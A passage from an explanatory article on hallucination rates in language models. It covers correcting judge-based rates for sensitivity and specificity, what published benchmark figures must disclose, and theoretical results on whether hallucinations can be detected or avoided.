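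*q* = *hs* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*)

and solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

If a judge flags 20% of answers as hallucinated, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10/0.80 = 12.5%. At that rate, 100 of 800 answers would be hallucinated. The judge would flag 90 of these and 70 of the 700 sound ones, for a total of 160, or 20%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

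The uncorrected figure is too high here because most answers are sound, so false alarms outnumber missed hallucinations. At a true rate of 50%, the two kinds of error would cancel out, and above that the uncorrected figure would be too low. Judge error therefore biases the measured rate as well as adding noise. With this judge, a model with a true rate of 5% appears to have 14%, and one with a true rate of 80% appears to have 74%, so the difference between them shrinks by a fifth, from 75 percentage points to 60.

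The correction works badly at low rates, the ones developers most like to publish. A judge with a specificity of 90% flags 10% of answers even if none is hallucinated. If it flags 4% of a new model's answers, the formula gives −7.5%. This impossible result means that either the judge's specificity on these answers must be higher than the assumed 90% or the sample was too small.

The problem could affect Vectara's leaderboard, which scores how faithfully models use supplied documents. Tamber, Bao and colleagues write in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the leaderboard has relied since 2023 on HHEM, Vectara's own hallucination detector. Voss reports a 3.3% hallucination rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash on this leaderboard. If the detector wrongly flagged even 3% of faithful summaries, false alarms could account for almost the whole rate.

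Uncertainty about the judge's accuracy makes the corrected rate uncertain too. If the 90% specificity comes from a check of 100 sound answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. With 20% of answers flagged, the corrected rate would then be between 4% and 17%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. Only more human labels would narrow this range, because running the judge on more answers does not improve the specificity estimate.

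The formula is also accurate only if the judge errs as often on the new answers as on the ones people checked. Suppose a second model also has a true rate of 12.5%, but writes longer answers, on which the judge's specificity is only 80%. The judge flags 29% of them, and correcting with the old specificity of 90% gives 23%. The second model would appear to hallucinate almost twice as often as the first, and the correction would make the comparison look more trustworthy than it is. It is safest to estimate the judge's errors separately for each model, or at least for each type of answer. Even then, the correction can't fix a wrong definition of hallucination.

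Correcting a reported hallucination rate for the judge's errors requires separate rates for false alarms and missed hallucinations, which an overall agreement rate doesn't provide. Fan and colleagues checked the HalluHard judge on about 120 claims. It agreed with two people's consensus on 97.0% of verdicts about whether the source existed and 87.9% of verdicts about whether it supported the claim. Suppose the same 12.1% disagreement about support applies to Opus 4.5's research answers with search, 29.5% of which the judge found unsupported. The rate by human standards would be about 17% if every disagreement was a false alarm and about 42% if every one was a missed hallucination. The true rate is probably in between, but the agreement rate alone can't narrow the range. The HalluHard judge is still better than SAFE, which agreed with the two people on 81.8% of verdicts about support.

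### Figures from the laboratories

GPT-5's 1% error rate on LongFact, a public test, is the share of claims that are wrong, not the share of answers that contain an error. If each answer contains 30 claims and errors are independent, about 26% of answers would have at least one error. In practice errors cluster, so the share would be lower, but still well above 1%.

Internal tests are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports Google's statement that Gemini 4 Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in Google's own tests. The report gives neither rate, so the fall could be from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon had the higher hallucination rate, at 11% compared with 4% for Argon. Both results could be right if Carbon keeps closer to its sources when it has some, but attempts more questions from memory and gets more of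 them wrong.

A new model's error rate can also look better because of which older model it is compared with. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi concluded from Google's 217-page safety report that hallucinations were down, but complained that it was often impossible to tell what the scores meant. Google had also compared Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, always choosing comparisons that put Argon ahead. The clearest case was about flattery of the user, not hallucination, but the same selection could make any error rate look better.

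### What a published rate must disclose

Counts of correct, wrong, partial and declined answers are the most useful figures to publish, because readers can use them to calculate whichever rate they need. For long answers, the equivalent figures are the number of claims checked, the number that failed, and the share of answers with at least one failure. The number of conversations matters too, because claims from the same conversation are not independent. HalluHard's 1,500 claims per subject come from only 100 conversations, so the margin of error is wider than it would be for 1,500 separate questions.

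Two rates are comparable only if the following also match, or if someone has measured the effect of the difference:

- The definition of a hallucination, including whether a true claim with a bad citation counts.
- The version of the question set and how its makers selected the questions.
- The model's settings, such as reasoning effort, access to search and the number of turns.
- The instructions, especially whether they invite the model to abstain or mention a penalty for errors.
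- The judge, with its sensitivity and specificity on a sample of the answers in question.

The tested system may also include more than one model. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback, which sends requests flagged as unsafe to another Claude model. In the September tests, other models produced about 4% of the output across the Intelligence Index. This is a reasonable way to test what customers use, but some answers credited to Fable 5.1 may have come from another model.

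An adequate report of Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate could be quite short. At its high setting and without search, the model answered about 59% of 3,000 difficult questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and it declined or only partly answered the rest, as graded by GPT-5.6 Luna. Readers would still need the grader's error rates on Carbon's answers to tell how many of the answers marked wrong were actually wrong.

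## Whether detection is possible in principle

Graders and detectors tend to improve along with the models they are built on, which raises the question of whether their mistakes could eventually become too rare to need correcting for. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that, even with unlimited computing power, whether perfect detection is possible depends on what the detector learns from. Some cases defeat every possible detector that learns only from true statements, but a very simple detector always succeeds if it also receives statements labelled false. How much these results matter for real detectors depends on the proofs' premises.

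### The detection game

Karbasi and colleagues treat detection as a game against an imaginary adversary, who makes the task as hard as the rules allow. A "language" in this game is just a set of statements. The rules are as follows:

- There is a numbered list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. Each contains exactly the statements that would be true in one possible world.
- The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the true language, *K*, and also picks a set *G*, which contains everything the model can output. The model hallucinates if *G* contains any statement outside *K*.
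- The adversary reads out the statements in *K* one at a time. The order is free and repeats are allowed, but every statement in *K* has to come up eventually.
- After each statement, the detector may test finitely many statements to see whether they are in *G*. It can also look up which statements belong to which candidate. It then gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates.

The detector succeeds if its verdict is always right after some point. It may be wrong for a long time before then, and it does not have to identify when it has reached that point. A list of candidates is solvable only if a single detector succeeds for every *K* on the list, every *G* and every order.

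### Detection is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when a learner could identify *K* from the same examples. E. Mark Gold posed that problem, called language identification, in 1967.

One direction is straightforward, because a learner that can identify *K* can be turned into a detector. The detector takes the learner's current guess and searches a growing list of statements for one that is in *G* but not in the guessed language. Once the guess has settled on *K*, the search will eventually find a false statement in *G* if there is one.

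For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. The learner can discard any candidate that lacks a statement already read out. This never eliminates a candidate that contains all of *K* plus other statements, because every example fits it. The learner therefore runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if that candidate were the model's output. The detector will eventually flag every candidate that contains statements outside *K*, and the learner picks the first candidate on the list that is neither discarded nor flagged.

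In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists of candidates allow identification. Each candidate must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its statements that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. Once these statements have appeared, the learner can guess that candidate without risking that the truth is a smaller one inside it. For example, let the candidates be the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because any candidate that contains 6 also contains all its multiples. The learner can guess the multiples of the largest number that divides every example so far.

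### A case that defeats every detector

Now let the candidates be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all natural numbers. Suppose the number *n* stands for the statement "it is possible to build a tower *n* storeys high". A finite candidate then means that there is a maximum height. The model asserts that every height is possible, so *G* contains all the natural numbers. It hallucinates exactly when there is a maximum. The detector may even know *G* in advance.

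Suppose that some detector always succeeds. The adversary can then proceed like this:

1. Read out 1 again and again. If this continued for ever, *K* would be {1} and the model would be hallucinating, so the detector must flag it at some point. The adversary waits for that.
2. Read out new numbers in order: 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this continued for ever, *K* would be all the natural numbers and the model would be right, so the detector must withdraw the flag at some point. Say it does so at 57.
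3. Read out 57 again and again. If this continued for ever, *K* would be {1, …, 57}, so the detector must flag the model again.
4. Go back to step 2, starting at 58, and repeat the cycle without end.

Each cycle adds at least one new number, so every natural number eventually appears. *K* is therefore the set of all natural numbers, and the model never hallucinates. But the detector has changed its verdict infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it always succeeds. Because the detector is a fixed procedure, the adversary can work out its responses beforehand rather than react to them.

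Angluin's condition fails here because the set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale. Any finite set of numbers has a largest member *m*, so it is also a subset of {1, …, *m*}. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes the same difficulty in Gold's original result, which concerns lists that contain every finite language and at least one infinite one.

### What labelled falsehoods add

In the second version of the game, the adversary reads out every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector checks whether each statement labelled false is in *G*. If one is, the detector permanently flags the model as hallucinating. Until then, it judges that the model does not hallucinate.

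If the model makes no false statements, this verdict is right from the start. If it makes one, the statement eventually appears with its label, and the verdict is right from then on. With towers limited to 57 storeys, the detector flags the model at the first number above 57. It uses neither the true statements nor the list of candidates, so it works whatever the possible worlds are.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, and conclude that labelled errors are essential. That support is limited because their detector only looks up existing labels. A real detector trained on a few thousand labelled answers has to judge unlabelled statements, and the theorem doesn't address whether it can. The proof also assumes that the labeller knows the truth and eventually labels every false statement. If the labeller marks a single true statement as false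 and the model can output it, the detector will keep reporting that the model hallucinates, even if it never does. Human labels are expensive and often wrong, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens if some are wrong.

### How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility result concerns everything a model could output and doesn't apply to a single answer. If *G* contains just one statement, a detector can flag it until it appears among the true examples, then drop the flag for good. A true statement will eventually appear, and a false one will correctly stay flagged. The same method works for any finite *G*. Deployed models have a maximum answer length, so the set of their possible answers is finite, though astronomically large, and strictly speaking the impossibility result doesn't apply to them.

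The method is useless in practice because it flags every true statement until someone reads it out, which could take arbitrarily long. Success "in the limit" has no deadline, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs a verdict now. The positive result about labelled falsehoods has the same weakness.

The verdict is also all or nothing, so a model that makes one false statement in a trillion counts as hallucinating, just like one that is wrong half the time. A model that samples words from its full probability distribution has a tiny chance of producing almost any sentence, so nearly every such model hallucinates by this definition. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a detector that only has to decide whether the rate of hallucination exceeds some threshold.

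Researchers have already relaxed the corresponding problem for generation, where the task is to produce new true statements. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow errors to continue forever as long as their rate stays under a limit. For example, a model that erred only on square-numbered statements (the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and so on) would make infinitely many errors, but only 1,000 in its first million statements, and its error rate would keep falling towards zero. They prove that for some collections of languages, the error rate can fall to zero but the number of errors cannot be finite. This does not settle whether a similar relaxation would make detection possible.

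The results may not depend much on the adversary's control over the order, which looks like the least realistic premise. According to Karbasi and colleagues, the results also hold when the examples come up at random. Knowing how often to expect each statement would help, because without that knowledge a statement's absence proves very little. Suppose the detector knew that 58 would come up once in every 1,000 examples on average if there were no height limit. The chance of never seeing it in 10,000 examples would then be about 0.00005, so its absence would be strong evidence of a limit.

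Karbasi and colleagues leave out prompts, errors in the examples and limits on computing power. They argue that an impossibility proved under these favourable conditions should carry over to practice, where detection is harder. Their argument is reasonable for these simplifications, but a detector in the game must also handle every *K* on the list and every *G*, which no real detector has to do. A detector that fails at this task may still work on the models people use and the questions they ask.

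### Inevitable is not the same as undetectable

Other papers argue that hallucination is inevitable. This does not imply that hallucination is undetectable, or vice versa.

Hallucination can be avoidable even where detection is impossible, because a generator only has to stay within some safe part of the truth, while a detector has to determine where the truth ends. If every candidate in the tower example also contains all true sums, such as 2 + 2 = 4, a model that states only sums never hallucinates. The adversary can still defeat any detector that has to judge a model that also declares every height possible. More generally, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that for every numbered list of infinite languages, a generator can eventually stop making errors.

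The reverse case comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define the truth as a computable function that gives exactly one correct answer to each question, and a model hallucinates if it ever departs from that function. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. List all the models in a given class and all the questions, then choose the truth so that it contradicts each model on one question:

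| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **no** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

If the table continues forever, every model gives at least one wrong answer. In a variation with more than two possible answers, each model is wrong on every question after a certain point.

So for any such list of models, there is a possible set of correct answers under which every model on the list hallucinates. The proof constructs these correct answers from the models' own answers, so it doesn't show that the actual facts about birthdays or capitals have this effect. Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem about all computable models does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge.

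These inevitable errors are detectable. The true function is computable, so a program that computes it can catch every mistake. Even a detector that has to learn from true examples would succeed in the game that Karbasi and colleagues describe. Each question has only one right answer, so a true example also shows that every other answer to that question is false. The detector can go through these false answers a few at a time and flag the model if the model gives one of them.

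Some of the problems that Xu and colleagues list as prone to hallucination are hard to solve but easy to check. One is to decide whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 14, 23, 31, 46 and 58, and the target is 100. If a model proposes 14 + 31 + 58, anyone can see that the sum is 103. With hundreds of numbers, finding a solution could be impractical, but checking a proposed one would still take only addition. (If the model replies that there is no solution, checking is much harder.)

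*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a second model cannot eliminate the first one's errors, because the inevitability theorem applies to the second model too. This is correct, since two models working together form a single computable system, which must also err under some conceivable ground truth. But the theorem does not show that the second model would miss the errors the first one makes in practice.

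### Questions that no program can settle

In some domains, errors are inevitable and perfect detection is impossible. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem. A model therefore can't answer correctly for every program, because another program could then use its answers to solve the halting problem. The same reasoning rules out a detector that correctly judges every claim of this kind. Some errors can still be detected. If a model wrongly says that a program will never stop, running the program for long enough will reveal the mistake, but if it wrongly says that the program will stop, running it may never do so.

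In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024), Banerjee and colleagues draw on the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that neither better models nor fact-checking can eliminate hallucinations. They conclude that every stage, from collecting the training data to generating the text, has a non-zero probability of causing one. But a non-zero probability can be extremely small, and a question such as the year of someone's doctorate is decidable, since a checker can settle it by finding the university's record.

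Allowing a program to abstain does not remove the limit entirely. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers formal theories to which Gödel's theorem applies, in which some statements can be neither proved nor refuted. Even if "I don't know" is an allowed answer, no program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. A program could search through all possible proofs, but the search would never end on a statement with neither a proof nor a refutation. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on some provable or refutable statements.

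Imamura points out that this limit does not apply to decidable theories, in which an algorithm can settle every statement. One example is Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. Decidability may not help much in practice, though. Xu and colleagues include Presburger arithmetic among their hallucination-prone problems because the time needed to settle a statement can grow doubly exponentially with its length.

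None of these theorems shows how often a model errs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the result of Xu and colleagues and prove that the probability of an error can still be made arbitrarily small. Suppose a model errs on every question longer than 10,000 characters and on no others. It errs on infinitely many questions, but if only one question in a million is that long, its error rate is one in a million.

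The proof requires enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long the questions will be. It assumes nothing about the structure of language, so the amount of data could be enormous, and it does not guarantee that actual models will reach such rates. But it does support Suzuki and colleagues' conclusion that diagonal arguments cannot explain the hallucinations people meet in practice. The causes must lie in the data or the algorithms, and Kalai and colleagues would add the scoring rules that reward guessing.

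### Karpowicz's theorem

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the problem in the way a model combines what it knows. The paper treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and an interest in the outcome. Ideally, an answer would have four properties:

- Every part reports its knowledge truthfully.
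- The answer carries no more confidence than the parts supply.
- Every relevant part contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

The main theorem is that no mechanism can secure all four if the parts contest a fact, meaning roughly that they all hold it and compete to assert it. The proof uses a result from auction economics that payments must follow a certain formula to make honesty each bidder's best policy. For contested facts, these payments cannot sum to zero. In the model, a sum of zero means no extra confidence.

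Karpowicz illustrates the tension with a model that is asked how trade talks ended but only has information that they took place. An answer with a made-up 15% tariff cut would be satisfying but untruthful, while a bare "I don't know" would leave out relevant information that the model has.

Despite the paper's title, the result is conditional and concerns confidence. Karpowicz states that it does not prove that every model or every question must fail, or that the resulting answer is false. In a related theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the measure of extra confidence is positive whatever the network answers. A tiny example network correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox" and still scores 5.56 on this measure. The score also changes if two parts are counted as one, although the output stays the same. The measure therefore can't be used to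 distinguish a hallucination from a sound answer.

The paper separately claims that no internal signal can settle in every case whether an answer is true, because truth depends on the world outside the model. The model that named Keir Starmer as prime minister in both June and August is an example. Karpowicz accepts that internal signals can still predict errors on average, which is all most probe developers hope for.

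### Detection in restricted domains

A proof that no detector works in every case still allows for detectors that work in some, such as questions with a single right answer. SimpleQA contains only questions of this kind by design. Knowing the right answer to such a question rules out all others, whereas knowing that a 57-storey tower is possible doesn't rule out a 58-storey one. In practice, this kind of detection needs a reference answer, so it works only where someone has recorded one.

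Checking an answer against supplied evidence is another restricted task. Karpowicz proves that a program can always do it if the answer contains finitely many claims and there is a procedure for deciding whether the evidence implies each one. Like any test of faithfulness, this check doesn't establish that the answer is true. People can disagree about what a passage implies, so ordinary prose rarely meets the second condition exactly, and real checkers only approximate the procedure.

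Detectors based on internal signals offer no guarantee, but they can be useful within a domain. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several such signals on errors of increasing severity. On the most severe errors, the best signal reached an AUROC of 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. The best signal for mathematics was not the best for the other two subjects, so a developer would have to choose and test one for each use.

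Dubanowska and colleagues recommend giving up the search for a general hallucination detector and working on narrower, clearly defined problems. Two examples are determining whether a model has any information about a given person or thing, and whether its answer comes from the supplied text or from what it learned in training. A detector for unfamiliar names would not catch a mix-up between Obama's birthplace and the city where his career began, but researchers could define exactly what it should catch and measure how often it does.
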